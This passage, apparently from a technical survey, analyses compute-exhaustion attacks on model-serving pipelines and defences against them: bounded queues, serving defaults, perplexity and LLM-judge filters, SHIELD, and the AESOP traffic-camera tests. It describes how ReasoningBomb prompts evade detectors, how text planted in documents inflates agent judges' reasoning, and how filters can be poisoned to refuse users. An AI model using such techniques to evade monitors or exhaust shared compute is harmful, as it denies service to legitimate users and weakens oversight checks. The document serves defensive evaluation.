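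None of these tests included an attacker, and PARD was not built to resist one. It ranks requests by the time they have left, and a new attack input has as much time left as a new legitimate request. Its estimates also assume that each model's running time is predictable. A frame with 80 phantom cars looks ordinary until the detector has processed it, so PARD could not discard it because of the phantoms before then.

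Two of Zhao and colleagues' tests suggest how an attacker might exploit these estimates. When each request took one of two branches at random, PARD's drop rate was 5–21% higher than in the same pipeline without the choice, because it could not predict which branch a request would take. An attacker who steers requests onto the slower branch would probably cause larger errors. In the other test, a language model rewrote a question, the system searched for relevant text, and a second model answered. Early discarding reduced the drop rate by 22%, but 17% of requests still failed. The failure rate would have been 11% if the length of the rewritten question had been known in advance, which is unrealistic. Attacks that lengthen a model's output would make the output length even harder to predict.

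### Silent and visible loss

In Li and colleagues' test, 96.7% of detections were lost silently. The system could make such losses visible by attaching the number of discarded crops to each frame's result. Anyone using the result would then know it was incomplete, but not which cars were missing.

A few settings determine whether messages lost from a full queue go unnoticed. RabbitMQ is a message broker, which holds queues of messages for other programs. According to RabbitMQ's *Queue Length Limit*, a full queue discards its oldest messages by default. The operator can make it reject new messages instead, but the sender is notified only if it has turned on confirmations. The broker can also move discarded messages to a separate "dead-letter" queue, where the operator can count and inspect them. That queue needs a limit too, or an attack will fill it.

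When a system discards a request from outside, it usually returns an error code, so the user can see that the request was refused. Dynamo, NVIDIA's software for running models across many machines, returns the code 503, "service unavailable", when all its workers are busy. NVIDIA's *Request Rejection* describes a counter that records refusals by model and type of request, which lets the operator see the total. A fallback answer, as in Bounded Escalation, is harder for the user to notice unless the system labels it.

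Telling clients that their requests were refused can increase the load, because they try again. Suppose every client in the running example, including the attacker, immediately repeats a refused request once. The load rises from 5.5 to about 10.5, and the queue refuses 90% of attempts. After both attempts, 82% of requests still fail, the same share as without retries, because the server's capacity has not changed. Retries work better when clients spread them out until the overload has passed. NVIDIA's sample code for Dynamo roughly doubles the wait after each failure, up to a minute, and adds a random fraction of a second so that clients don't all retry at once.

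### What serving software does by default

Several widely used servers have no limit on their queues unless the operator sets one. Triton, NVIDIA's general-purpose model server, keeps one queue per model. NVIDIA's *Batchers* lists settings for the maximum queue size and for the longest time a request may wait before Triton rejects or defers it. Operators can also create priority levels with their own limits, which allows the separation described above. But Triton Inference Server's *Dynamic Batcher* gives a default of 0 for both the queue size and the waiting time, and Triton treats 0 as no limit. Triton rejects requests that time out by default, but no request times out if there is no time limit.

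A feature request in the vLLM project, copied in June 2025, describes the language-model server's waiting queue as unbounded. vLLM added every request to the queue, however long it had grown. In April 2026, the contributor chaunceyjiang (2026) proposed limiting the number of unfinished requests and returning a 503 error for any beyond the limit. Reviewers found that the shared count was not updated when requests finished, and that two processes checking it at the same moment could both admit a request. The first error would eventually make the server refuse everyone, and the second would let a burst of requests exceed the limit.

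Amazon's SageMaker HyperPod enforces the limit in a separate program in front of the model. AWS's *Configure request limits for your HyperPod inference model deployment* explains that the operator sets how many requests may run at once and how many may wait, for up to 60 seconds. If the limits are ten running and five waiting, a sixteenth request immediately gets an error that states both limits. If the operator limits running requests but sets no queue size, the program immediately rejects every request above the limit. The default error code is 429 (Too Many Requests). Operators can choose 503 instead, so that a load balancer tries another copy of the model. This helps if one copy is unusually busy, but not if the attack has overloaded all of them, because the next copy's queue is also full.

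Leaving requests unlimited by default avoids unexpected refusals in normal use. TorchRL, PyTorch's reinforcement learning library, sets no default limit on how many requests each client may have in progress, "so the guard never throttles by surprise". Operators who want backpressure have to set a limit themselves.

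## Filtering inputs with a trained classifier

A full queue refuses ordinary requests and attack inputs at about the same rate. A trained filter is meant to refuse only the attack inputs, before the service spends much computation on them. This lowers the attack share a in the load formula. Inputs the filter misses keep their full amplification, so even a few can add a lot of load.

### Five kinds of filter

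| Filter | Data it uses | When it runs | Computation it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on input features | Measurements such as text length or image brightness | Before the model | Very little |
| Perplexity test | Probability of each token in the prompt | Before the model | One pass through a small language model |
| Language-model judge | Full text of the prompt, sometimes also the start of the answer | Before or during generation | A run of a second language model, often longer than a second |
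| Activation-sparsity monitor | Share of zeros among a network's intermediate values | During the first layers | Counting, plus the layers already run |
| Length predictor | The model's internal state after reading the prompt | Between prefill and decoding | A very small network, plus prefill for refused prompts |

A classifier learns from labeled examples which combinations of input feature values indicate an attack. The traffic pipeline in the next section uses one such classifier, a support vector machine. A classifier of this kind can recognize only attacks whose feature values resemble those in its training examples.

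A perplexity test measures how predictable a text is. For a prompt of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

where p is the probability that a language model gives each token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Ordinary prose scores low and gibberish scores very high. Because the score is an average, a short jumble barely changes it in a long text. If five tokens with a probability of one in 100,000 appear in a 1,000-token prompt that otherwise has a perplexity of 20, the total rises only to about 21. Testing short stretches separately would expose the jumble, but it would also flag product codes, foreign names and program code.

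A language-model judge takes the prompt and a description of compute-exhaustion attacks as input, and returns a verdict on whether the prompt is an attack. Unlike a perplexity test, it can take into account the meaning of a readable prompt.

An activation-sparsity monitor can detect attacks on chips that skip multiplications by zero. Many image networks use ReLU, which turns negative values into zeros. An attack input produces fewer zeros, so the chip skips less work. In *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024), Müller and Quiring found that this happens mainly in the first few layers, so a monitor could stop an image early. They also found that nearly uniform images have the same effect, so a camera pointed at fog or a blank wall might set off the alarm. The monitor has to read layer outputs while the model runs, which requires access to the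 model, as *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) notes. A company that rents a model through an API doesn't have that access. The survey by Gu and colleagues lists sparsity monitoring as a lightweight warning signal but gives no recall or false-positive rate.

*ReasoningBomb* uses a length predictor to train its attack but does not test the predictor as a defense. The predictor is a small network that estimates how long the reasoning will be from the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt. On new prompts, it identified which of two would produce longer reasoning about 71% of the time, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.56 with the true lengths. It did equally well on a model it had not been trained on. However, these figures exclude prompts that reached the test's limit of 16,384 tokens, which an operator would most want to find.

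Even a perfect length predictor could not reliably detect attacks, because hard questions also produce long answers. On Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, the attack prompts produced 19,698 tokens on average, and mathematics competition problems produced 12,662. A filter that refused prompts with long expected answers would also refuse many people with hard questions.

### How much recall a filter needs

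A filter with recall R lets through a fraction 1 − R of the attack inputs. In the running example, where ordinary traffic uses half the capacity, the load is then

load = 0.5 · [(1 − a) + a · (1 − R) · A]

if the filter refuses few legitimate requests. This stays below 1 only if

R > 1 − (1 + a) / (a · A)

With an amplification of 1,000, the minimum recall depends on the attack share as follows.

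| Attack share | Load without a filter | Minimum recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 0% |
| 1% | 5.5 | 89.9% |
| 10% | 50.5 | 98.9% |
| 50% | 250 | 99.7% |

When attacks make up 1% of inputs, the filter can miss at most about one attack input in ten. At 10%, it can miss only one in 91. An attacker can therefore defeat a filter with 90% recall by sending more of the same inputs, which in the example means five a second instead of one every two seconds.

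These minimums leave the service at the threshold of overload, where queues are already long. Keeping the load at 0.75 with an attack share of 1% requires a recall of 94.9%.

A filter needs much lower recall when the amplification is smaller. *Chatter Attack* (2026) reports answers up to 31.5 times the normal length on grade-school math problems. If the work grew by the same factor, a 10% attack share would bring the load to about 2, and 65% recall would be enough to prevent overload.

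Average recall can also overstate the protection, because an attacker can choose which inputs to send. Most filters classify the same input the same way every time. If a filter catches 90% of an attacker's inputs, the attacker needs about ten attempts to find one that gets through, and can then send it repeatedly, with the filter catching none of the repeats. An operator can prevent this by recording inputs that used excessive compute and refusing repeats, which forces the attacker to find a new input each time.

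### Refusals of legitimate inputs

Suppose a filter has a recall of 90% and wrongly refuses 1% of legitimate inputs. Out of 10,000 requests, it refuses:

| Attack share | Attack inputs refused | Legitimate inputs refused | Share of refusals that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 90 | 9% |
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 52% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 92% |
| None | 0 | 100 | 100% |

The filter is equally accurate in every row, and only the attack share changes. Most services are not under attack most of the time, so the bottom row represents an ordinary day. At 50 requests a second, a filter with a 1% false-positive rate wrongly refuses about 43,000 requests a day.

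If 0.1% of inputs are attacks, a filter would need a false-positive rate of about 0.01%, or one in 10,000, for nine in ten of its refusals to be correct. A filter that wrongly refuses none of n legitimate test inputs could still plausibly have a false-positive rate as high as 3/n, so an operator would need to test about 30,000 legitimate inputs without an error to show that the rate is this low.

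The average refusal rate also doesn't show which customers are refused. Someone who regularly asks for long proofs, or who writes in a language that was rare in the filter's training data, may be refused repeatedly while most customers never notice the filter.

Wrongly refusing 1% of legitimate requests can still be worthwhile during an attack, because without a defense the running example would lose about 82% of all requests. An operator could therefore let the filter score every request but refuse only when the load is high. The operator could also put suspicious requests in a low-priority queue, so that a mistake delays a legitimate request instead of refusing it. This works only if the server can interrupt a request or run it on separate hardware. Otherwise, an attack input that starts when the load is low still occupies the whole system for ten seconds.

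### The detectors that missed ReasoningBomb

The attack in *ReasoningBomb* uses a language model trained to write short, readable prompts that cause very long reasoning. The researchers tested whether existing kinds of detector would flag these prompts before they reached Qwen3-32B.

The input detector combined a perplexity test with a judge, and flagged a prompt if either one did. The perplexity test used GPT-2, a small, older language model, and its threshold was the highest perplexity found among ordinary factual questions. The judge was OpenAI's GPT-4o, instructed to look for prompts designed to waste computation. The output detector also used GPT-4o, which read only the first 2,000 tokens of the answer and was asked whether the reasoning was repeating itself. The joint detector flagged a request if either the input or output detector did.

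ReasoningBomb got past the input detector 99.8% of the time, the output detector 98.7% and the joint detector 98.4%. The next table gives the share of prompts each detector flagged from ReasoningBomb, five other attack sources and two sets of legitimate questions. Among the other attacks, CatAttack adds a short distracting phrase to a question, and OverThink places a decoy problem in text the model retrieves.

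| Prompts | Average answer, in tokens | Input detector | Output detector | Joint detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary factual questions | 1,394 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Competition mathematics | 12,662 | 0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Engorgio | 199 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| AutoDoS | 5,477 | 100% | 13.3% | 100% |
| CatAttack | 5,034 | 2.7% | 0% | 2.7% |
| OverThink | 2,556 | 10.0% | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| Puzzles from an untrained model | 12,369 | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
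| ReasoningBomb | 19,698 | 0.2% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

In the running example, a recall of 1.6% would reduce the load from 5.5 to 5.4. The detectors did well against Engorgio, but refusing its prompts saved no compute because, on Qwen3-32B, those prompts led to shorter answers than ordinary questions did.

The output detector flagged competition problems almost as often as attacks, so it barely distinguished the two. The compute it can save is also limited, because it needs generated text to analyze. By the time it has 2,000 tokens, the server has already generated more than an average answer to a factual question. Waiting longer would give the detector more evidence but waste more compute.

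The attack achieved these results without adapting to the detectors. Its training rewarded prompts for their predicted reasoning length and variety, and kept the writing close to the model's normal style. Puzzles from the same base model without that training got past the joint detector 97% of the time. An attacker who did train against these detectors could evade them only slightly more often.

The judge's instructions, which classed puzzles and complex reasoning tasks as normal, help explain the result. This is reasonable because customers ask for help with both. Stricter instructions would catch more attacks but also reject more legitimate requests. A judge can recognize gibberish quickly, but it may have to work on a well-written problem to find out whether the problem has a solution.

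The low false-positive rates are less informative than they look. The researchers set the perplexity test's threshold using the same factual questions they then used to measure false positives, so the test could not have flagged any of them. The only other legitimate prompts were 30 competition problems. The researchers did not try program code or non-English text, to which GPT-2 is likely to assign high perplexity.

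Gu and colleagues conclude in their survey that these results justify skepticism about the detectors tested, but not about every future detector. That seems right, since none of the detectors had been trained on examples of the attack. A classifier trained on such examples might do much better, at least until the attacker changed the prompts.

### SHIELD and learning from missed attacks

Sivaroopan, Thilakarathna and colleagues (2026), in *SHIELD*, report much better results from a detector that uses known attacks as examples. It checks each prompt in up to three steps, and refuses it as soon as one of them flags it:

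1. A similarity search turns the prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with those of known attack prompts. This takes 97 milliseconds.
2. A text match looks for known attack fragments inside the prompt, which takes 63 milliseconds.
3. A judge, a language model with 20 billion parameters, reads the prompt along with similar known attacks. This takes 1,600 milliseconds.

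The table compares SHIELD with a perplexity test and with a judge that has no examples. The figures are F1 scores, which combine recall with precision (the share of refusals that are correct) and reach 100 for a perfect filter.

| Attack | Type of text | Perplexity test | Judge alone | SHIELD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDoS | Readable | 36.5 | 87.6 | 100.0 |
| GCG-DoS | Gibberish | 96.1 | 96.9 | 99.9 |
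| EOGen | Mixed | 95.8 | 81.3 | 95.3 |
| RL-GOAL | Gibberish | 99.2 | 93.7 | 99.6 |

Sivaroopan and colleagues write that SHIELD consistently scored highest, but the perplexity test did slightly better on EOGen. Their results otherwise support using both kinds of filter. The perplexity test takes little compute and catches gibberish, but detecting readable attacks requires a judge with good examples.

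An operator can't determine from an F1 score alone how many legitimate prompts a filter will refuse. On a test set in which half the prompts are attacks, a score of 95.3 could come from a recall of 91% with no false positives, or from a recall of 95% with a false-positive rate of 4.7%. If 1% of live traffic were attacks, the first filter would refuse no legitimate prompts, while the second would refuse almost five for every attack it caught.

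SHIELD began with 15 examples of each attack in its database, so these scores measure how well it recognizes known types of attack. In a case study of a new type, SHIELD starts with examples of gibberish attacks only, and a readable AutoDoS prompt gets past all three checks. When the model produces an abnormally long answer, SHIELD tests parts of the prompt on an isolated copy of the model to find the cause. It then adds the prompt to its database and revises the judge's instructions, and it catches a reworded version the next time.

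This method works against an attacker who keeps using variations on one idea, but the first prompt of each new type still does its full damage. *ReasoningBomb* suggests how an attacker could make more prompts count as new. Rewarding its attack model for variety lowered the average similarity between prompts from 0.99 to 0.54, where 1 means identical. SHIELD refuses prompts whose similarity to a known attack exceeds 0.6. The two papers measured similarity with different tools, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but a varied set of prompts would still make a search for similar prompts less effective.

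The four attacks used to test SHIELD came from earlier work and did not target SHIELD. Sivaroopan and colleagues describe protecting such a defense against adaptive attackers as an open problem. The best detector results therefore come from tests against attackers who did not adapt to the detector. The attacker in *ReasoningBomb* had not tried to evade the particular detectors tested there either, but still bypassed them at high rates.

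### How a filter can cause an outage

An attacker can try to make a filter refuse other people's requests. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes such attacks on safeguards that check prompts for harmful content. The attacker either tampers with the safeguard's training data or inserts text into the software a victim uses to send requests, so that the safeguard misclassifies harmless prompts as dangerous. The victim's requests then fail even though the service has spare capacity. The same approach could work against a filter for compute-exhaustion attacks. If many users' prompts include the same company template or shared document, a few words added to it could get all of them refused. A filter that learns from missed attacks could also add a common phrase to its blocklist if it misidentifies the harmful fragment.

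A system must also handle the requests it refuses. In *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021), Lorenz and colleagues studied this problem in image classifiers that give an answer only when they can prove that small changes to the image would not alter it. Otherwise the classifier abstains, and a fallback such as a human operator takes over. The researchers tampered with the training data so that the classifier abstained whenever an image contained a trigger they had chosen. They concluded that a fallback must be able to handle the system's full load, because an attacker can divert every request to it.

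The same reasoning applies to a filter whose refused requests go to manual review or to a slower, safer model. In the running example, a filter with a false-positive rate of 1% sends half a request a second to this fallback on an ordinary day. If attack inputs make up 10% of the traffic and the filter catches 90% of them, the fallback receives about five requests a second, ten times as many, and is overloaded even though the filter works as intended.

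A filter's own computation can use up a server's capacity even without an attack. If a judge requires as much computation as an ordinary request and runs on the same hardware, it doubles the load in the running example from 0.5 to 1. SHIELD's early checks do little to reduce this added load because only the prompts they refuse skip the judge. Every legitimate prompt goes through all three checks, which takes about 1.8 seconds. That delay may be acceptable before a minute of reasoning, but it would be unreasonable for a request that takes ten milliseconds.

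A judge that reasons before giving its verdict is also a target for compute-exhaustion attacks. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, studied judges that approve each action of an AI agent, a language model that uses tools such as a web browser. Text planted in a page or document made the judges generate 13 to 63 times as many tokens as usual across eight models, and in one system a single check took up to 148 times as long. Attacks designed for ordinary chatbots increased the judges' work by at most 20%, so the attacker had to target the judge specifically. When several agents shared one judge, a single poisoned document made the other agents wait about two minutes.

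If the judge has a time limit, the operator must decide whether to allow or block a request when the limit expires. Zhou and colleagues tested both options in an online shop with a 30-second limit. When the system allowed actions after a timeout, the agent submitted a payment without a completed check. When it blocked them, 34 of 55 actions failed and the agent finished three of ten tasks, compared with five without an attack. Ten tasks are too few for a precise comparison, but both options have drawbacks whatever the exact figures. A filter against compute exhaustion that allows requests after a timeout lets expensive inputs through, while one that blocks them refuses legitimate customers whose prompts took too long to check.

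Sivaroopan and colleagues propose a strict token limit for the judge, which is easier to justify than one for the main model because a verdict can be short. They would treat a prompt that makes the judge reach the limit as suspicious and set it aside for later inspection. This limits the judge's computation but causes more false positives on long or complicated prompts.

### The case for filters

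If a filter runs before the model, the model does no computation on the inputs the filter catches. Preprocessing may leave some of that computation in place, and a queue between models acts only after the earlier models have run.

In principle, filters also leave legitimate heavy users alone. A token limit applies equally to a customer who needs a 30,000-token proof and an attacker who provokes an equally long answer. A filter can accept the proof and refuse the attack if something in the prompts distinguishes them. In their survey, Gu and colleagues compare the two approaches by who controls the harm from their errors. The operator chooses the threshold for a limit on work, which affects legitimate users who exceed it, whereas an attacker can keep searching for inputs that increase a filter's error rate.

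A filter does not depend on the client's identity, unlike per-client rate limits and PD3F's reputation scores. Once an operator has added an attack prompt to the blocklist, a Sybil attacker gains nothing by sending it from a thousand accounts. A text match like SHIELD's can refuse each copy in well under a tenth of a second, even when the attacker hides the prompt inside a longer one.

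## The four defenses tested on one pipeline

Researchers tested most of the defenses above against different attacks on different systems, so their results are hard to compare. In *AESOP*, Li and colleagues tried several of them on one pipeline with the same attacked images. The pipeline is a version of the traffic camera from the first example, built with fully trained models. The team added random noise to the images, smoothed them, trained a classifier to refuse attacked ones, and limited the queues between models. They also tried batching and a stricter confidence threshold.

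The four defenses did not include a rate limiter or a fair scheduler. Neither would have done much, because a camera is a single client that sends frames at a steady rate.

### Steering work to the plate reader

In the trained pipeline, a detector called RT-DETR finds the objects in each frame. It sends people to two models that locate and recognize faces, and cars to DeepLabV3, which finds and reads license plates. Another model writes a caption for every frame, and a final step looks up the recognized faces and plates in a database.

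Processing a detected car takes about 32 times as many operations as processing a detected person, according to the published figures for these models. An attacker therefore gains most by making the detector report cars that aren't there. AESOP estimates how much the work on each branch could grow, then alters the image to produce false detections of the type the chosen branch handles. In the main tests, the attacker had full access to the models and could change each pixel by up to 4% of the brightness range, or about ten levels out of 255.

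Li and colleagues first measured the attack on five simpler pipelines without defenses. The table compares it with the best of three earlier attacks that target only the detector. All figures are multiples of the normal value.

| Pipeline | Operations, best earlier attack | Operations, AESOP | Latency, AESOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressway surveillance | 117 | 2,407 | 263 |
| Wildlife monitoring | 22 | 2,028 | 419 |
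| Smart-home alerts | 7 | 870 | 2 |
| Missing-child alerts | 112 | 622 | 5 |
| Traffic monitoring | 103 | 329 | 303 |

Phantom Sponges, one of the earlier attacks, reduced the total work on two pipelines to 96% and 73% of normal. It floods the detector with boxes, but these pipelines do most of their computation in later models, where the attack did not increase the work.

An attacker doesn't need the target's exact detector. When Li and colleagues prepared images on one detector and used them against two others, the number of operations rose 3.6- to 58-fold.

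The headline figure of 2,407 should be read with some caution because the five simpler pipelines used untrained models. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this limits any conclusion that depends on the models' accuracy. On the trained pipeline, which they used to test the defenses, total operations for ten images rose about 66-fold, from 3.3 trillion to 215 trillion.

The traffic row also appears to show the wrong attack. Its operation count and latency match the figures in a later table for an attack aimed at people, the branch that AESOP would reject. The attack multiplied operations by 983 and latency by 87 when aimed at cars, compared with 336 and 305 when aimed at people. Li and colleagues explain that the many short face-recognition calls run mostly one after another, each with a fixed overhead, while a GPU handles the longer plate-reading calls more efficiently. The most damaging branch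 therefore depends on whether the operator is short of computation or time.

The measurements don't show the 32-to-1 ratio either. On the trained pipeline, removing 3,739 calls to the plate model saved 85.7 trillion operations, or about 23 billion per call. That is a fourteenth of the published 332 billion, perhaps because the published count is for a full-size image rather than a small crop of a car. In the untrained traffic pipeline, a car took about 10 billion operations and a person about 3 billion. Where both branches can be compared, the plate branch needed about three times as much computation.

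### When every frame is an attack

The first tests of the defenses used ten images, all attacked. With so few images, the p99 time is essentially that of the slowest image. "Queue" in the table means that the queues between models held at most 100 items and discarded the rest.

| Configuration | Images per second | Plate-model calls | Dropped | p99 time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.578 | 6 | 0 | 4.7 s |
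| No attack, queue | 0.550 | 6 | 0 | 4.7 s |
| Attack, no defense | 0.006 | 9,315 | 0 | 917 s |
| Higher threshold | 0.009 | 5,576 | 0 | 863 s |
| Higher threshold, batching | 0.018 | 5,576 | 0 | 484 s |
| Queue, batching | 0.354 | 304 | 9,011 detections | 27 s |
| Queue, higher threshold | 0.291 | 215 | 5,361 detections | 37 s |
| Queue, higher threshold, batching | 0.396 | 199 | 5,377 detections | 23 s |
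| Noise | 0.047 | 850 | 0 | 194 s |
| Smoothing | 0.020 | 1,812 | 0 | 478 s |
| Classifier | 0.019 | 1,895 | 8 images | 514 s |

Without a defense, each attacked image caused about 930 calls to the plate model. At roughly 0.19 seconds a call, one image kept the model busy for about three minutes, and the camera processed images about 100 times more slowly than normal.

The detector gives each object a confidence score, and the pipeline ignores objects below a threshold. Raising this threshold from 0.25 to 0.5 removed 40% of the plate calls. The rest remained because the attack gives the false cars high scores. A higher threshold can also make the pipeline miss genuine cars that are distant or partly covered. Li and colleagues did not test the higher threshold on clean images alone, so it is unknown how many genuine cars would be missed.

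Batching let the models process 16 items at once, which halved the running time by reducing call overhead. The plate model still processed all 5,576 items, with the same total number of operations. In the load formula, batching raises the capacity C but leaves the amplification A unchanged. It would help an operator as much under normal traffic as during an attack.

Bounded queues had by far the largest effect on throughput. They restored it to 50–69% of the clean rate by discarding 96.1–96.7% of the detections. The 69% figure somewhat overstates the queue's effect, because that run used batching and the clean run did not. Without batching in either run, the pipeline with a bounded queue processed 0.291 images a second, or 53% of the 0.550 it processed on clean images.

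The pipeline still called the plate model 33 to 51 times as often as it did on clean images. Total operations were only 2.0 to 2.7 times the clean figure, because the detector and the other models account for most of the operations on a clean image. An operator who pays for plate recognition by the call would care about the increase in calls, while one who pays for a whole machine would care about the increase in total operations.

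Ten images are also too few to show how the queue behaves in a long attack. The queue starts empty, so the first 100 items enter without displacing anything. Those items may account for a third to a half of all the plate calls in these runs, so a longer attack would probably have a slightly higher drop rate.

### Throughput and useful results

These throughput figures count an image as finished even if the queue discarded nearly all of its detections. Goodput, which excludes late results, would be more informative. Zhao and colleagues, four of whom also worked on AESOP, used goodput to evaluate PARD, their early-discarding system. They found that the rule for discarding matters a lot even without an attacker. In one bursty workload, two existing systems at their worst completed only 30% and 21% of incoming requests on time, and in some time windows they did worse than a system that discarded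 nothing.

AESOP's queue discards items only when it is full, regardless of their deadlines. At 0.19 seconds a call, the last of 100 waiting crops would be ready after about 19 seconds. If a result is useful for only four seconds, about 80 of the 100 places hold work that will finish too late. Limiting the queue to about 20 places, or discarding expired crops, would avoid that work. Neither change would help the plate model distinguish real cars from false ones, and Li and colleagues tested neither.

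### The dropped detections were nearly all false

Li and colleagues conclude that a camera with bounded queues would fail to record 96% of passing vehicles during an attack. Their measurements don't support that figure. The ten clean images led to six plate calls, so the attacked versions probably contained about six genuine cars among 9,315 detections. Nearly all the detections the queue discarded were therefore false, and an operator would want those discarded.

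The paper does not report what happened to the genuine cars. The 96% estimate assumes that the queue drops genuine cars at the same rate as false ones and that every frame is an attack. Li and colleagues did not test bounded queues on a mixture of clean and attacked images.

The other measurements suggest that the loss would be much smaller in mixed traffic. Suppose one frame in 100 is an attack. The plate model can process about five cars a second without batching, and clean frames send it about 0.4 cars a second. An attacked frame fills the queue, but a place opens up 0.19 seconds later, usually well before the next genuine car arrives. Cars in later frames would wait up to 19 seconds, but nearly all would get through. Most of the lost cars would be those in the attacked frame, or about 1% of all cars.

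If every frame is an attack, the queue never empties. Whether the system keeps a real car then depends on the car's place in the detector's list, as in the earlier example with 16 false cars per frame. The system could lose nearly all the real cars or keep most of them, so 96% is one of many possible results.

In their survey, Gu and colleagues cite these runs as the clearest case of what they call clipping, where an existing limit in the system turns a delay into dropped or incomplete results. The harm therefore has to be measured in lost results as well as in time. This interpretation holds regardless of exactly how many vehicles were lost. They describe the outcome as discarding 96.7% of the pipeline's data, which is correct for detections but gives little indication of how many vehicles were lost. They found no defense shown to contain an attack through a whole pipeline, from the extra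 computation to the final outcome, and name AESOP, an attack paper, as the closest evidence available.

### Mixtures of clean and attacked images

For the next tests, Li and colleagues mixed one, five or ten attacked images into batches of 100. They repeated each test with five random selections, and the table gives averages. Without an attack, 100 images led to 64 plate calls, and the pipeline processed 0.662 images a second.

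| Defense | Plate calls at 1% | Plate calls at 5% | Plate calls at 10% | Images per second at 1% | Images per second at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 999 | 4,647 | 9,325 | 0.319 | 0.037 |
| Noise | 242 | 960 | 2,058 | 0.579 | 0.160 |
| Smoothing | 364 | 843 | 1,874 | 0.523 | 0.183 |
| Classifier | 450 | 1,201 | 1,950 | 0.523 | 0.175 |
| Higher threshold, batching | 806 | 3,352 | 6,610 | 0.686 | 0.111 |

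Attacking 1% of the images halved the undefended pipeline's throughput, and attacking 10% cut it to about an eighteenth of normal.

Noise reduced throughput on clean images by only 2%, and smoothing by only 4%. The number of plate calls changed from 64 to 63 with noise and to 70 with smoothing, so the detector still found about as many cars. Li and colleagues did not check whether the plate model still read the plates correctly. The median filter used for smoothing could blur the characters on a small plate.

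Li and colleagues report that with preprocessing, the number of plate calls was still 4 to 6 times the clean level when 1% of images were attacked, and about 30 times when 10% were. Preprocessing worked about as well in both cases, and the increase came from the larger number of attacked images. A clean image caused 0.64 plate calls on average and an undefended attacked image about 930, an amplification of about 1,455. With noise or smoothing, an attacked image in the 10% tests still caused about 180 to 200 calls, an amplification of about 300.

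The bracket in the load formula is 0.99 + 0.01 · 300, or about 4, at a = 0.01, and 0.9 + 0.1 · 300, or about 31, at a = 0.1. Without a defense, the formula predicts 15.5 times the clean number of calls at 1% and 146 times at 10%, and the measured ratios were 15.6 and 146. A residual workload is therefore hard to interpret without the attack share. An operator who reads that smoothing leaves six times the normal work might buy six times the hardware, and an attacker could overwhelm that hardware by sending more of the same images.

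At 10%, noise, smoothing and the classifier each removed about four-fifths of the plate calls. The classifier either stops an image completely or lets it through unchanged, whereas noise and smoothing usually removed part of an image's extra work. The tests with one attacked image show this, because the number of calls varied much less between runs than it would have if each image had kept all or none of its false cars. Partial reduction makes the work more even, but an image the classifier misses still occupies the plate model for minutes.

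The result for noise is less certain than the others. When all ten images were attacks, noise left 850 calls. In the 10% mixture, which also contained ten attacked images, it left about 2,000, excluding the clean images' share. Each run draws new random noise, which could cause some variation, but the gap is about three times the standard deviation among the mixed runs, and the paper does not explain it.

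The five repetitions are also weaker evidence about the attack than they appear, because Li and colleagues seem to have drawn from the same ten attacked images throughout. The undefended totals at 10% match those in the first tests and barely vary. The repetitions changed the clean images and the order, but at 10% they could not show how well a defense handles new attacks.

### The classifier's eight catches in ten

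The classifier is a support vector machine, which learns a boundary between two groups of examples. Li and colleagues trained it on 900 clean images and 90 attacked ones. They report that it is unreliable when attacks are rare and no better than having no defense when every image is an attack, because there are then no clean images to separate from the attacked ones.

The tables suggest a simpler explanation. The classifier had 80% recall in both tests, refusing eight of the ten attacked images in the 10% mixture and eight of ten when all the images were attacks. This is expected, because a trained classifier judges each image separately from the rest of the traffic.

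When every image was an attack, the classifier reduced plate calls from 9,315 to 1,895, also about 80%, and cut the running time from 1,805 seconds to 529. Throughput was still only about 3% of normal, because the two images it missed took nearly nine minutes together. An operator would find the pipeline unusable at that rate. The classifier still works, but its recall is too low for this much attack traffic, as in the earlier table of minimum recall.

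The results at 1% are unreliable for a similar reason. Each run contained only one attacked image. The classifier caught it in three runs, which reached 0.66–0.67 images a second, and missed it in two, which reached 0.30. One image can only be caught or missed, so the results split into two groups, though Li and colleagues treat the split as a failure of the defense. With a recall of 80%, the classifier would miss the image in two or more of five runs about a quarter of the time. In a day's traffic with hundreds of attacked images, the hourly averages would vary far less.

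The false-positive test was also small. The classifier refused none of the 100 clean images, and the number of plate calls stayed at 64. By the rule given earlier for a test without errors, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 3%.

Li and colleagues note that an attacker could adapt to the classifier, but they report no adaptive attack on it or on the preprocessing. GateDrain's adaptive attacks restored almost all the extra work that preprocessing had removed, so the reduction of four-fifths is best read as an upper limit. Two of the ten attacked images also got past the classifier without being adapted to it, so an attacker could send those two again.

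### Normal throughput with twelve times the plate calls

At an attack share of 1%, batching with the higher threshold looks like the best defense by throughput, but the pipeline made 806 plate calls, 12.6 times the 64 that clean traffic caused. It processed 0.686 images a second, slightly more than the 0.662 it processed on clean images without batching.

Throughput stayed normal because batching made the whole pipeline faster, and the attack used up the gain. Li and colleagues did not run clean images with batching, so the size of that gain is unknown. In the all-attack test with batching, each plate call took about a tenth of a second. At that rate, the 742 extra calls would take about 74 seconds, half of the 147-second run. This estimate is rough because some of the models run at the same time, but the attack may have used a large part of the pipeline's capacity.

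An operator who watched only the frame rate would not notice the attack. The first sign might be a larger bill, or a pipeline that fails during an ordinary rush hour because the attack has used up its spare capacity. Counting the calls to each model per image would reveal the attack at once, since the normal average is below one and an attacked image causes hundreds.

Call counts are also more reliable here than operation totals. In the mixed tests, two runs each made exactly 1,021 plate calls, but their reported totals are 41 and 82 trillion operations, and nothing in the set-up explains the difference.

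### Which costs a traffic camera can bear

Each defense loses data, adds work or wrongly refuses inputs, and how much that matters depends on the application. Gu and colleagues make a similar point in their survey about the harm from late results. Under SlowTrack, an attack that slows object tracking, a simulated self-driving car crashed in about 95% of runs, compared with about 30% under earlier attacks. If a car stopped safely whenever its camera processing fell behind, a similar delay would only interrupt the journey.

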